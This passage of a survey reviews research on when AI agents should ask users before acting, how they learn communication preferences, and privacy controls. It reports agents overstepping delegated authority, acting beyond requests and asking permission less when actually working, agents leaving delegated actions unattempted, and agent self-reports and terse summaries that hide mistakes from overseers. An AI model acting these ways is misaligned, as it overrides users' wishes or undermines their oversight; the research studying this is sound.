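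| Cost of being bypassed, $B$ | Which decisions she wants to make herself, however they turn out | Her complaints about actions that went well | The evidence often appears only after the agent has acted |

Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. LookOut could also learn how long someone read a message before scheduling anything, and delay its offer accordingly. Users could set the thresholds for asking and acting themselves, which avoids much of the guesswork. If Ines tells the agent to ask before any purchase she can't cancel, it doesn't need to estimate $B$ for those purchases.

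A mistake also causes more trouble if the agent builds on it. If the agent picks the wrong date for Munich and then books a flight, a hotel and a dinner around it, Ines has four things to fix. Even so, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically worked from start to finish, leaving users to inspect only the final result.

People also differ in how much quality they would give up for some peace. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) represents this as

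$$U_\lambda(\tau) = R(\tau) - \lambda A(\tau)$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the task, $A(\tau)$ measures how much attention the agent's questions demanded, and $\lambda$ is the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of that demand. Two people who want exactly the same trip can still want different numbers of questions because their $\lambda$ differs.

Sometimes the agent can look for the answer instead of asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled an agent that can search existing records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the records contain the answer with probability $p$, and each search finds it with probability $\alpha$ when it is there, then after $k$ failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

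$$\frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ines's old messages mention how she feels about non-refundable fares, and each search would find an existing mention half the time. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search's chance falls to 21%, and after two it falls to 14%. At some point, the agent should stop searching and ask.

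The model separates the cost of notifying a person from the costs of answering and of waiting for the answer. An agent with plenty of other work may therefore do better to ask sooner, because the person can reply while the agent carries on. If Ines has four agents running, a question from one delays her answers to the others, so the cost of a question also depends on who else is asking. Wang and colleagues proved that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always optimal. Their method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules in 864 simulated cases. However, the model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the agents already know all the probabilities and costs, most of which an agent working for Ines would have to estimate.

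### Predicting when a person will step in

An agent could learn from past interruptions how likely a person is to object. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with a web agent. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 trajectories. Ten of the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each person chose the other ten. The agent highlighted its next step on the page, and the person could pause it or take over at any time.

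The prediction task goes step by step. Before each action $\hat{a}_t$, a model sees the current page $o_t$ and the trajectory so far, and estimates

$$p(y_t = 1 \mid o_t, \hat{a}_t, \tau_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the person intervenes at that step and 0 otherwise.

Guo and colleagues also grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how many steps they took themselves, how late they stepped in, and whether they then returned control to the agent.

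| Style | When the person steps in | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent does nearly all of the task |
| Collaborative | At selected points, relatively early | The person makes a short correction and hands back control |
| Hands-on | Often, and relatively late | The person and the agent keep alternating |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | The person tends to finish the task alone |

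The clustering method was set to find four groups among only 20 people, so it would have returned four whether or not people fall into four types. The differences still matter for an agent, because a collaborative user may welcome an early question that a hands-off user may find unnecessary.

After training on CowCorpus, two open models predicted much more accurately when people would intervene. One went from being right at 23.9% of steps to 85.3%, and the other from 18.3% to 81.7%. But people intervened at only 14.7% of the test steps, so a model that never predicts an intervention would also be right 85.3% of the time.

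The next table shows how often each policy would have asked during the 251 test steps, calculated from the published rates. Interventions occurred in 37 of those steps.

| Policy | Accuracy | Times it would ask | Interventions it anticipates, out of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 85.3% | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and allowed to reason | 64.1% | 95 | 21 |
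| Always ask | 14.7% | 251 | 37 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to which of these policies a user would prefer, because it weights a needless question and a missed intervention equally. Suppose each question takes a minute of the user's time, and a correctly timed one saves all the time the user would have spent intervening. The trained model then beats never asking if an intervention takes more than 2 minutes. Gemini beats the trained model if it takes more than about 6, and asking at every step is the best policy if it takes more than about 10. The least accurate policy in the table could be the right one for Ines's flights.

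Guo and colleagues then built the trained predictors into an agent that asked for input only when it expected the user to intervene. Sixteen people rated it on six questions about effort, control and speed, and their average rating was 36.8% higher than the earlier agent's. This is encouraging, but the study did not assign people to the two agents at random. Only four of the 16 had used the earlier agent, and its ratings came from the first round of the study.

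An agent can also predict an intervention without knowing whether the person wanted to be asked. Some participants intervened because the agent had ignored a preference, or because its choices made them realise that they cared about the brand of toothpaste. Others stepped in because the agent was stuck in a loop, or to solve a captcha, which doesn't imply any objection to what the agent planned to do.

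It is harder to notice when an agent asks too little than when it asks too much, because a user who never intervenes may be happy with the agent or may not be watching. Guo and colleagues left the hands-off group out of the prediction tests because it had no interventions to predict. An agent trained only on such a user's history would learn never to ask, even if the user would have wanted a say before it spent money. Researchers could check for this by pausing the agent at random steps and asking people whether they would have wanted to be consulted.

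### Asking for permission and asking for facts

Suppose Ines tells her agent to put the final report in the archive, but two files are called "final report". The agent needs to ask her which one she means. If she tells it to clean up her downloads and it is about to delete a file permanently, it may have all the information it needs but still lack her permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models can tell these situations apart. In each of 156 short scenarios, a model reads an instruction, some context and a proposed action, then chooses to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse.

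The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios, with 12 pairs for each of four features. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ only in that feature. The table shows how the share of decisions to act changed in the riskier version of each pair.

| What differs within the pair | Change across ten models, in percentage points | Change in the annotators' majority label |
|---|---|---|
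| Whether the user asked for this action | −78 to −100 | −8 |
| How costly a mistake would be | 0 to −65 | −10 |
| Whether the user can undo the action | −17 to −63 | −10 |
| Whether other people will see the result | +2 to −17 | 0 |

The models and the human annotators disagreed most about actions that went beyond the user's request. In one pair of cases, the agent proposes to move a meeting to 3 p.m. after the user has asked either for that change or only for a report on calendar conflicts. When the user had not asked for the action, the models almost always stopped acting, but the share of annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. Most annotators still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 such cases.

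These results do not show that users want agents to be this free with their calendars. The annotators were three computer science students, not the people whose meetings would move. All three gave the same answer in only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Their agreement was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The other rows are less informative than they look. The annotators favoured acting in almost none of the stakes scenarios and all of the visibility scenarios, so these labels had little room to change. Pochampally also found that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility differed in something besides the intended feature.

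A high score on this benchmark doesn't show that a model can tell when to ask. To demonstrate this, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. The rule requests information if the text contains certain phrases, asks permission if certain risky words appear outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. Its decisions matched the annotators' 69.1% of the time, more often than those of eight of the ten models, but they differed between the two versions of a scenario in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The model with the highest agreement, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 73.4%, was equally likely to act in both versions of every pair that varied the stakes. Such a model might ask about the hotel swap as often as about the non-refundable ticket.

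The models also asked less when they had to do the work themselves. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and let the models ask a question at any point.

| Model | Asked permission when judging a proposed action | Asked when doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
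| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

All ten models asked less often in the second setting. Part of the drop may be harmless, since a model doing the task can choose a safer action that needs no permission. Among other differences between the settings, the models no longer saw a proposed action, and the second setting's instructions didn't mention permission. The result is a good reason not to trust an agent's answer about whether it would check with the user first, though it doesn't explain why the models asked less.

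The three models that Pochampally tested applied explicit rules almost perfectly, with balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on cases for acting and cases for asking) between 97.3% and 100%. So a clear instruction from Ines about purchases may work better than a sophisticated guess at what she would say. The form of the question matters too. When a model asked only for permission and the user replied "yes", it went ahead 97.5% of the time. When it combined the request for permission with a choice of alternatives, it went ahead after a "yes" only 65% of the time, since "yes" doesn't indicate which alternative the user wants.

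### Learning from one developer's approvals

Most people won't write a rule for every kind of action, and they may not know in advance what they want to check. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent that uses a developer's past decisions to try to learn what that developer wants to check. Of the 21 experienced programmers they surveyed first, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

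Hedwig handles each proposed action as follows:

1. It checks the action against hard constraints, such as never writing to the folder with the settings of the live system. Approvals do not loosen these constraints.
2. It describes the action with 13 features $x$, including the size of the change, how much code it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions.
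3. It combines the features into a score between 0 and 1, using weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

4. If the score is above 0.90, the action goes ahead silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90 it goes ahead but appears in a summary, and below 0.20 the agent stops and asks.
5. After each decision by the developer, it adjusts the weights. The standard update is $w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - s)\,x$, where $y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

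The agent becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more likely to ask about an important file after the developer refuses three. The developer can inspect the thresholds and withdraw trust from one part of the project without resetting the rest. Hedwig also stores the developer's written corrections and gives the relevant ones to the model before a new task.

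The thresholds look lenient by the standard of the ask-or-act rule. If the score were the probability of approval, Hedwig would carry out an action with a score of 0.25 despite a 75% chance of an objection. If asking takes one minute, acting makes sense in that case only if undoing the mistake takes less than 80 seconds. Many code edits can be undone that quickly, but Hedwig does not yet take reversibility into account. However, the score may not be an accurate probability, and separate checks stop some actions, such as plans that change several files.

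Shukla and colleagues tested the system with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, on two small tasks with 11 file changes in total. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which changes each developer would want to check.

| Developer | Checks needed | Hedwig | Claude Code with the developer's rules in a text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times and covered all 4 | Asked twice and covered 2 |
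| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Did not ask |

Hedwig suited the cautious developer better, but it would have annoyed the permissive one. Each result comes from a single run, and no real developer took part. The test therefore shows that the mechanism can produce different behaviour for different people, but not that people would be happier with it.

Once an agent that learns from approvals starts taking an action without asking, the developer no longer approves or refuses it, so the agent stops receiving the evidence that would show it was wrong. A longer study could measure this problem. If the developer gave the earlier approvals out of habit, the agent will have learned to skip the questions that the developer wasn't reading. Asking about a small random sample of the actions it now takes without asking would provide some evidence, but would add a few needless interruptions.

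### Help nobody asked for

An agent can also notice something useful to do before anyone mentions it. Suppose it reads that a strike will stop Munich's airport trains the evening Ines lands. It can stay silent, offer to book her a car, or book one. Let $p$ be the probability that she wants a car. If she wants one and the agent stays silent, she spends 4 minutes booking it herself. If she doesn't and the agent books one, she spends 10 minutes cancelling it. Answering an offer takes her 1 minute either way.

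| Choice | Average cost to Ines, in minutes | When it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $4p$ | $p$ below 25% |
| Offer | 1 | $p$ between 25% and 90% |
| Book the car | $10(1-p)$ | $p$ above 90% |

Horvitz derived the same pattern of two thresholds for LookOut. The range in which an offer is best depends on how busy the user is. If Ines is in a meeting and would lose 3 minutes to an interruption, an offer is never the best choice. The agent should then stay silent if $p$ is below about 71% and book the car if $p$ is higher, unless the agent can wait until the meeting ends.

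People often object to the timing of unrequested help even when they like its content. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested a game's AI helper with ten players, and four complained that it interrupted them. One said it gave feedback on every update, even unfinished ones. Several of the same players valued its explanations when they asked for them.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) examines how far people want an agent's help to go, which it calls intervention depth. An agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest an action for the user to review, or carry the action out. Thirty students and professionals read scenarios in which a user had already told the agent how far it could go, and then chose between two agents. When the agents' work was equally good, participants preferred the one that respected the user's wishes in 88.3% of comparisons.

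Some comparisons made participants choose between help that followed the user's instruction about whether to ask first and help that was complete. In one, a language learner wanted a review session added to the calendar, with notes on three phrases and their translations, and had told the agent to get confirmation every time. One agent added a complete session without asking. The other left out a translation but asked before adding anything. When the user had required approval, participants chose the incomplete help from the agent that asked in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, they chose the incomplete help that followed this instruction in only 15.0% of comparisons, and otherwise chose the complete help from the agent that asked unnecessarily.

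So these participants minded an unauthorised action more than an unnecessary question. Each percentage comes from only 60 comparisons, and the missing details were minor. Participants might have chosen differently if the agent that asked first had got the whole session wrong. The scenarios also stated the user's preference, so the study measured how much people value the right depth, but not whether an agent could infer it.

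One overstep can have a lasting effect on trust. Oh and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in an agent over a simulated week in which it always did the tasks correctly. When the agent went from respecting the user's preferred depth to violating it, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale. The reverse change raised it by 1.27. In one sequence, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the agent's last action as appropriate. An agent that counts only the minutes needed to undo an action will therefore underestimate $C$.

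Participants also cared about when the agent did the work. They accepted only 26.7% of offers of correct help that competed with their current task, but 97.8% of offers of help prepared overnight that needed fixing the next morning. The immediate help used up computing power or an AI allowance that the user needed for something else, which helps explain the gap. In a fairer comparison, the immediate help took ten minutes to review and didn't put other work at risk, and participants still preferred the overnight version 64.4% of the time. One participant who preferred immediate help wanted to be able to correct the agent if it went wrong.

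Current agents often fail to match the depth a user wants. In simulations with 23 combinations of model and harness, the best model, Claude Opus 5, matched it 52.4% of the time. When the user had delegated the whole action, agents made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases. In DelegationBench, however, models often acted where the annotators would have stopped. Agents therefore err in both directions, and making them more cautious everywhere would reduce unwanted actions but leave more delegated actions unattempted.

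Language model judges mostly missed these failures. Their trust ratings followed the quality of the work far more closely than whether the agent had respected the user's preferred depth. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, by Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), lists as an open problem how to measure whether an intervention was warranted, which judges that overlook missing permission will not solve.

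A new agent also has to decide how much unrequested help to offer before it knows its user. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on a week of simulated daily life for each of 1,000 invented people. They sorted preferences about unrequested help into five categories: when it is welcome, which areas of life matter most, how much control the user keeps, how the assistant phrases things, and how it adapts to the setting. The assistant then adjusted to each real user from simple feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised responses, and their satisfaction and trust rose over several sessions. The assistant bases its first guess about a user on the simulated population, but real people's preferences may not follow the same patterns.

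Asking users when they want help also has limits, because they can mispredict their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important reason to want an AI draft, but their choices depended mainly on how much effort the text would take to write. Systems designed around people's stated preferences did worse than systems that ignored them. If Ines tells her agent to draft replies to urgent emails, it should do so, but it should also notice if she deletes its drafts of one-line replies and keeps its draft of a long, non-urgent complaint to an airline.

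## Preferences about communication during the work

Suppose two agents book Ines the same flight and hotel for the Munich trip. The first names each site before searching it, asks about dates, bags and hotels in three separate messages, and reports a failed card payment with the error code and two possible causes. The second asks all three questions in one message, retries the payment without mentioning the failure, and sends the itinerary. Ines prefers the second agent, but her colleague Henrik, who once paid twice for a room after a booking site failed halfway, prefers the first.

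Li and colleagues created *PrefIx* to score agents on differences like these, which they sort into four dimensions. Transparency and auditability covers how much the agent shows of its tools and sources. Interaction pace and flow covers how it presents and collects information. Strategy and initiative covers how far it moves ahead by itself, and robustness and adaptability covers what it does when something fails. The dimensions contain 14 attributes with two or three settings each, for a total of 31 settings.

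| Attribute | Settings a user may prefer |
|---|---|
| Choice of tool | Explain it with reasons; mention it briefly; leave it out |
| Tool parameters, such as search filters | Show them with reasons; show the main ones; show none |
| Sources | Cite them; leave them out unless asked |
| Confirmation | Before every action; once for a group of actions; never |
| Presentation | Short and linear; a summary first, with details on demand |
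| Missing information | Ask for everything at once; ask piece by piece |
| Ambiguity | Clear it up in one message; clear it up gradually |
| Independent steps | Run them together; run them in turn, with an update after each |
| Initiative | Act once the goal is clear; wait for a go-ahead |
| Number of tools | Pick the best one; run several and compare |
| After a failure | Stop the work; continue with the other parts |
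| Replacing a failed tool | Switch without asking; get approval first |
| Retrying | Retry silently; report the error and check first |
| Error reports | A brief notice; the cause and a possible remedy |

A few of these preferences go beyond communication. Asking for confirmation also concerns the agent's authority to act, and running several tools to compare them is closer to a process preference.

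### Messages as tool calls

Researchers can easily record which tools an agent calls and in what order, but tone and timing are harder to score. Li and colleagues therefore gave their agents 13 extra tools for communicating, an approach they call interaction-as-a-tool. Ten of these display information, such as the source the agent is about to use, without pausing the work. The agent uses the other three to ask for confirmation, missing information or clarification, and must wait for the reply.

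For each setting, the researchers wrote down the calls that would satisfy it. If a task needs actions A and B, an agent whose user wants to confirm every action should ask, do A, ask again, and do B. An agent whose user wants one confirmation should ask once and then do both. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how closely the agent's actions match the expected sequence.

The expected sequences are too crude for some settings. The sequence for acting once the goal is clear is the same as the one for waiting for a go-ahead, a single call to the tool that does the task. If a user wants to approve any change of tool, the expected sequence includes a notice but no question, so an agent could follow it exactly and still switch without approval. The judge also reads a description of the preference, so it may catch some of these cases.

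### How much agents gained by adapting

The tasks came from an existing test of tool use, but were made less specific so that the agent and the user had something to discuss. GPT-4.1 played the user, following one of the 31 settings without ever naming it. For example, a simulated user who wants no confirmations becomes impatient when the agent asks for one midway, and a user who wants to see sources asks where an answer came from.

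Four models did the tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent had a record of an earlier conversation that hinted at the preference, and instructions to adapt to those hints. In the other, it had no record and more general instructions. The same four models then rated seven aspects of the user's experience: the timing of the agent's initiative, coherence, whether the agent kept to the user's current goal, whether it kept its commitments, efficiency, mental load, and the experience overall. They rated fit with the preference separately.

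| Model | Experience, without and with adaptation | Gain | Fit with the preference, without and with adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.75, 4.19 | 11.6% | 3.14, 4.15 | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.18, 3.55 | 11.4% | 3.21, 3.93 | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.57, 3.70 | 3.8% | 3.43, 3.98 | 16.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.67, 3.80 | 3.6% | 3.32, 3.46 | 4.1% |
| Average gain | | 7.6% | | 18.5% |

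On the five-point scale, the average gains are about 0.3 points for experience and 0.6 for fit. All four models also made more of the correct tool calls, so adapting didn't hurt their performance on the task. Gemini started with the highest experience score and still gained the most, which fits poorly with Li and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models had less room to improve.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from inferring the user's preferences. The instructions for adapting also discouraged unnecessary messages and encouraged agents to combine several tool calls in one turn, which would help with many users. Giving some agents the same instructions but another user's history would separate the two effects.

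### What a short reply can mean

Suppose the agent asks Ines whether it should also search a second site, and she replies "just do it". Her reply has at least three plausible causes, and the agent should behave differently for each.

| Possible cause | What she would want next | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| She is in a hurry | Fewer messages today | A meeting in five minutes, and longer replies on other days |
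| She knows the subject well | Less explanation, but all the figures | Precise instructions, and corrections on points of detail |
| She distrusts the agent's explanations | Fewer assurances and more sources | She looks up the fares herself |

Suppose the agent starts with probabilities of 0.5 for hurry, 0.3 for expertise and 0.2 for distrust. If a hurried person would reply this curtly 60% of the time, and an expert or distrustful person 50% of the time, the reply moves the probabilities only to 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The agent has learned little about why Ines is being brief. Suppose she then asks where a price came from, which a hurried person would do 5% of the time, an expert 10% and a distrustful person 60%. Distrust is now the most likely cause, at 0.67. If the agent had responded to her first reply by hiding its sources, it would have made things worse.

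Repeated questions are just as ambiguous. If Ines asks twice which site a fare came from, she may want sources every time, or she may doubt this fare. She may also have missed the answer in a long message, in which case more detail wouldn't help.

Watching a person for longer is one way to tell a passing mood from a lasting preference. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, a follow-up by the same team, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users over 99 sessions spread across four months. They based the users on characters from two television comedies and changed names and places so that agents could not recognise them. Each user had separate settings for 14 attributes at work and in private life. The agents could infer these only from the users' reactions, and had to pick the right setting at each test.

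Random guessing would be right 45.2% of the time, and agents with no memory were right 49.6% of the time. Three memory systems that search past conversations for relevant passages did no better, at about 50%. Agents that read a simple text file of notes in full were right 59.2% of the time. The searches mostly returned the topics of earlier sessions. One user had objected to an unprompted reminder, but one system retrieved the reminder without the objection, and its agent then chose frequent reminders.

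With the text file, the agent wrongly carried a user's work settings over to private tasks, or the reverse, in 26.9% of cases where the two differed. Ines, for example, might want full explanations when she spends her firm's money and none when she orders a birthday present.

Even when the researchers told the agents the right setting, the agents almost always chose it but did not always follow it. For the five hardest settings, which included terse replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of replies followed the setting well, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings. One agent chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section giving three reasons for the day it had picked. This suggests that some failures to be brief come from the model's habits and would persist even if it guessed the user's preferences more accurately.

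### Whether simulated users behave like people

Simulated users are popular because they are cheap, never tire, and have preferences that the researcher knows exactly. But those preferences can be simpler than real ones. Each user in *PrefIx* has a single preference, so every hint is about that preference. A real person has views on all 14 attributes at once, and these can conflict, as when somebody wants short messages but a full account of every error. Zhou and colleagues came closer to this in ToM-SWE, where 15 profiles drawn from 453 real coding sessions combine several habits, including wordiness and the timing of questions. But a model reworded the developers' messages to match each profile, which probably made the hints clearer than in the original sessions.

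*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The people and the models played the same customers and dealt with the same agent. The table gives shares of the customers' messages.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
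| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to supply every detail at the start and to complain less when things went wrong. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with some. More capable models did not reliably behave more like people. A prompt based on these findings made one model more like people in some respects but less like them overall.

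Because of these differences, an agent trained on simulated users could read too much into ordinary bluntness when it infers preferences from style. Hardly any simulated customers write short messages, so the agent may take one as a strong sign of something, when it may mean very little, since nearly three in ten messages from real customers are short. The participants were acting out assigned tasks, though, and the counts rest partly on word lists, so the exact rates may differ for people doing their own work.

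The problem may also be worse for some groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

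A single model judge in *PrefIx* was not very reliable, scoring 0.49 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 means that judges agree perfectly. Averaging four judges raised the score to between 0.80 and 0.85. Five volunteers also rated 20 of the interactions, and their average ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.52 to 0.78, depending on the aspect rated. The correlation was highest for mental load (0.78) and nearly as high for fit with the preference (0.75).

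This is decent evidence that the judges rank conversations roughly as human readers would, although 20 conversations is a small sample. It is weaker evidence of how users would feel, because the volunteers used the same criteria as the judges and read conversations they had not taken part in. In the airline and retail study, Zhou and colleagues had the people who dealt with the agent rate it. Compared with those ratings, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness too high by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%. A comparison between two agents can still be sound if a judge overrates both equally, so the *PrefIx* gains are more credible than the scores. The gains still need to be tested in a trial where real users deal with both versions of the agent.

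### Short messages and the need to supervise

*PrefIx* scores seven aspects of the user's experience, but none of them measures whether the user would notice a mistake. An agent could score well on efficiency and mental load by leaving out a detail that would have made the user object.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found a related problem in a study of 180 real users. Each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two-thirds of the assistant's answers broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing to install a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

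| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People whose assistant asked questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also had some reason to accept more, because the answers they received followed the preferences they had just given, while the other group's were matched at random. But a better match doesn't make up for an error such as a missed deadline. People who had answered questions named the error less often when it was in a part of the plan that a question had covered (23% of cases) than when it was elsewhere (37%). Being asked about something may have reassured them that the assistant had dealt with it. The assistant that asked questions did better on the usual measure of satisfaction, although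 its users let more errors through.

People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they see everything it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants saw the agent's full record of steps and screenshots, and many found it wordy and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

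The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants correctly assessed 39% of the wrong results when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and several accepted an answer because the process looked reasonable. They correctly assessed 65% when given a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but took longer. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Each of the three summaries and the full record was one participant's favourite and another's least favourite. On average, participants liked the full record least but ranked it best for checking the agent's work, so what people prefer to read can differ from what they think they need to supervise an agent.

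In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record. Participants judged 77% of results correctly with this new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. But when they accepted a faulty result, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The green ticks beside each requirement may have contributed to the higher confidence, since they reflected the agent's own account of its work, including its mistakes.

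These participants did share some of the wishes in the *PrefIx* list. They wanted an overview with details on demand, and two wanted the agent to group its questions into a single interruption. They especially valued seeing the agent's assumptions. This suggests that when a user likes brevity, the agent should cut its narration first and still report the assumptions that affect the result and anything it failed to find. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the related point that a concise result can hide when the agent took the decisive action.

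"Booked, €310" would satisfy Ines's wish for a short message. "Booked, €310 without a bag, free to cancel until six" is only slightly longer, and it gives her details she could still act on. A developer could test such messages by planting errors, such as a wrong date or a missing bag, in some bookings and recording how often users catch them and how much they like the messages.

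## Preferences about what the agent may observe, keep and share

The agent gives the airline Ines's passport number to book the Munich trip. Suppose it also signs her up for the hotel's newsletter to get a discount, and enters the number there because the form has a field for it. Ines would accept the first use and object to the second, even though the number is equally sensitive both times, so a rule based only on which data are sensitive can't distinguish the two.

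The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, the view that privacy means information flows in ways that suit the setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters that describe a flow, and all five have to fit the norms of the setting.

| Parameter | Airline | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject (whose information it is) | Ines | Ines |
| Sender | Her agent | Her agent |
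| Recipient | The airline | The hotel's marketing department |
| Information type | Passport number | Passport number |
| Transmission principle (the purpose or condition) | To identify her as a passenger | In return for a discount |
| Does the flow fit the norms? | Yes | No |

*Capable but Careless* (2026) applies the theory to agents that operate a computer. It counts a violation when an agent breaches such a norm, not whenever the agent sends sensitive text. An agent can therefore leak information in a message it was right to send. For example, if it tells the hotel that Ines will arrive late because of a medical appointment, it leaks the reason, when the hotel needed only the arrival time.

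Researchers often measure these norms by showing people short descriptions of data flows and asking which are acceptable. The answers show what most people accept, but individuals can differ a lot. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 203 people in the United States decided what an imagined assistant could share. Participants withheld passport information in 54.0% of requests, although tasks often needed it. An agent can use norms to rule out the newsletter, but it can't learn from them whether Ines would rather type the number into the airline's site herself.

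### What users can set today

Kochar and colleagues sort privacy preferences by the stage of a task. They start from the principle that a request permits only the data use the task needs, and that any other use requires the user's explicit agreement. In October 2026 they audited the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies to see which preferences users can set. The table shows some of the results. The totals vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

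| Category | What a user can do | Products that offer it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Turn an AI feature on or off | 18 of 22 |
| Presence | Stop proactive suggestions and background activity | 8 of 24 |
| Collection | Stop the product keeping what she submits | 19 of 30 |
| Collection | Filter or mask sensitive data | 7 of 30 |
| Collection | Limit the capture of her screen and activity | 4 of 18 |
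| Secondary use | Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Secondary use | Keep her data out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Secondary use | Choose which connected services and third parties receive data | 18 of 30 |
| Secondary use | Refuse sale or sharing for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Secondary use | Refuse review by the company's staff | 6 of 30 |
| Persistence | Limit which apps, sites and files the agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
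| Persistence | Revoke the agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |
| Autonomy | Require approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |

The autonomy row overlaps with authority preferences. The audit covers what companies document, not whether the controls work, and it may have missed settings that appear only after login.

Some controls also do less than their names suggest. "Temporary" or "incognito" chats stay on the company's servers for 24 hours at Perplexity, 72 hours at Google's Gemini and 30 days at Anthropic's Claude. Only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default, so users often can't tell what happens if they do nothing.

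None of these controls lets Ines specify that only the airline should get her passport number. A few products let her mask sensitive data, and more let her choose which services receive data, but no type of control in the audit lets her choose who receives a particular piece of information. She could require approval for every action and catch the newsletter form herself, if she reads the request.

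Her instructions also have to reach companies she has never dealt with. Her agent may pass the booking to a travel company's agent, which passes her name and dates to a hotel's agent. Kochar and colleagues built a prototype in which an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' sites and sent a "do not log" preference with each request. The publishers that honoured it stopped logging, but the AI provider in the middle kept a nearly unchanged record of every call. Ines can check what an agent has kept if it runs on her own laptop, but she has to rely on what the company tells her if it runs on a company's servers.

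### Learning by watching

An agent can learn Ines's taste in hotels from her old bookings before it books one for her. With her preferences about information, it can't separate learning from acting, because it learns by observing and she has preferences about what it observes. If it reads her medical appointments to find out whether she minds, it has already done what she may object to. Even a record of her refusals can reveal private information. If she blocks the agent from reading any email from one clinic, the block shows that she has dealings with that clinic.

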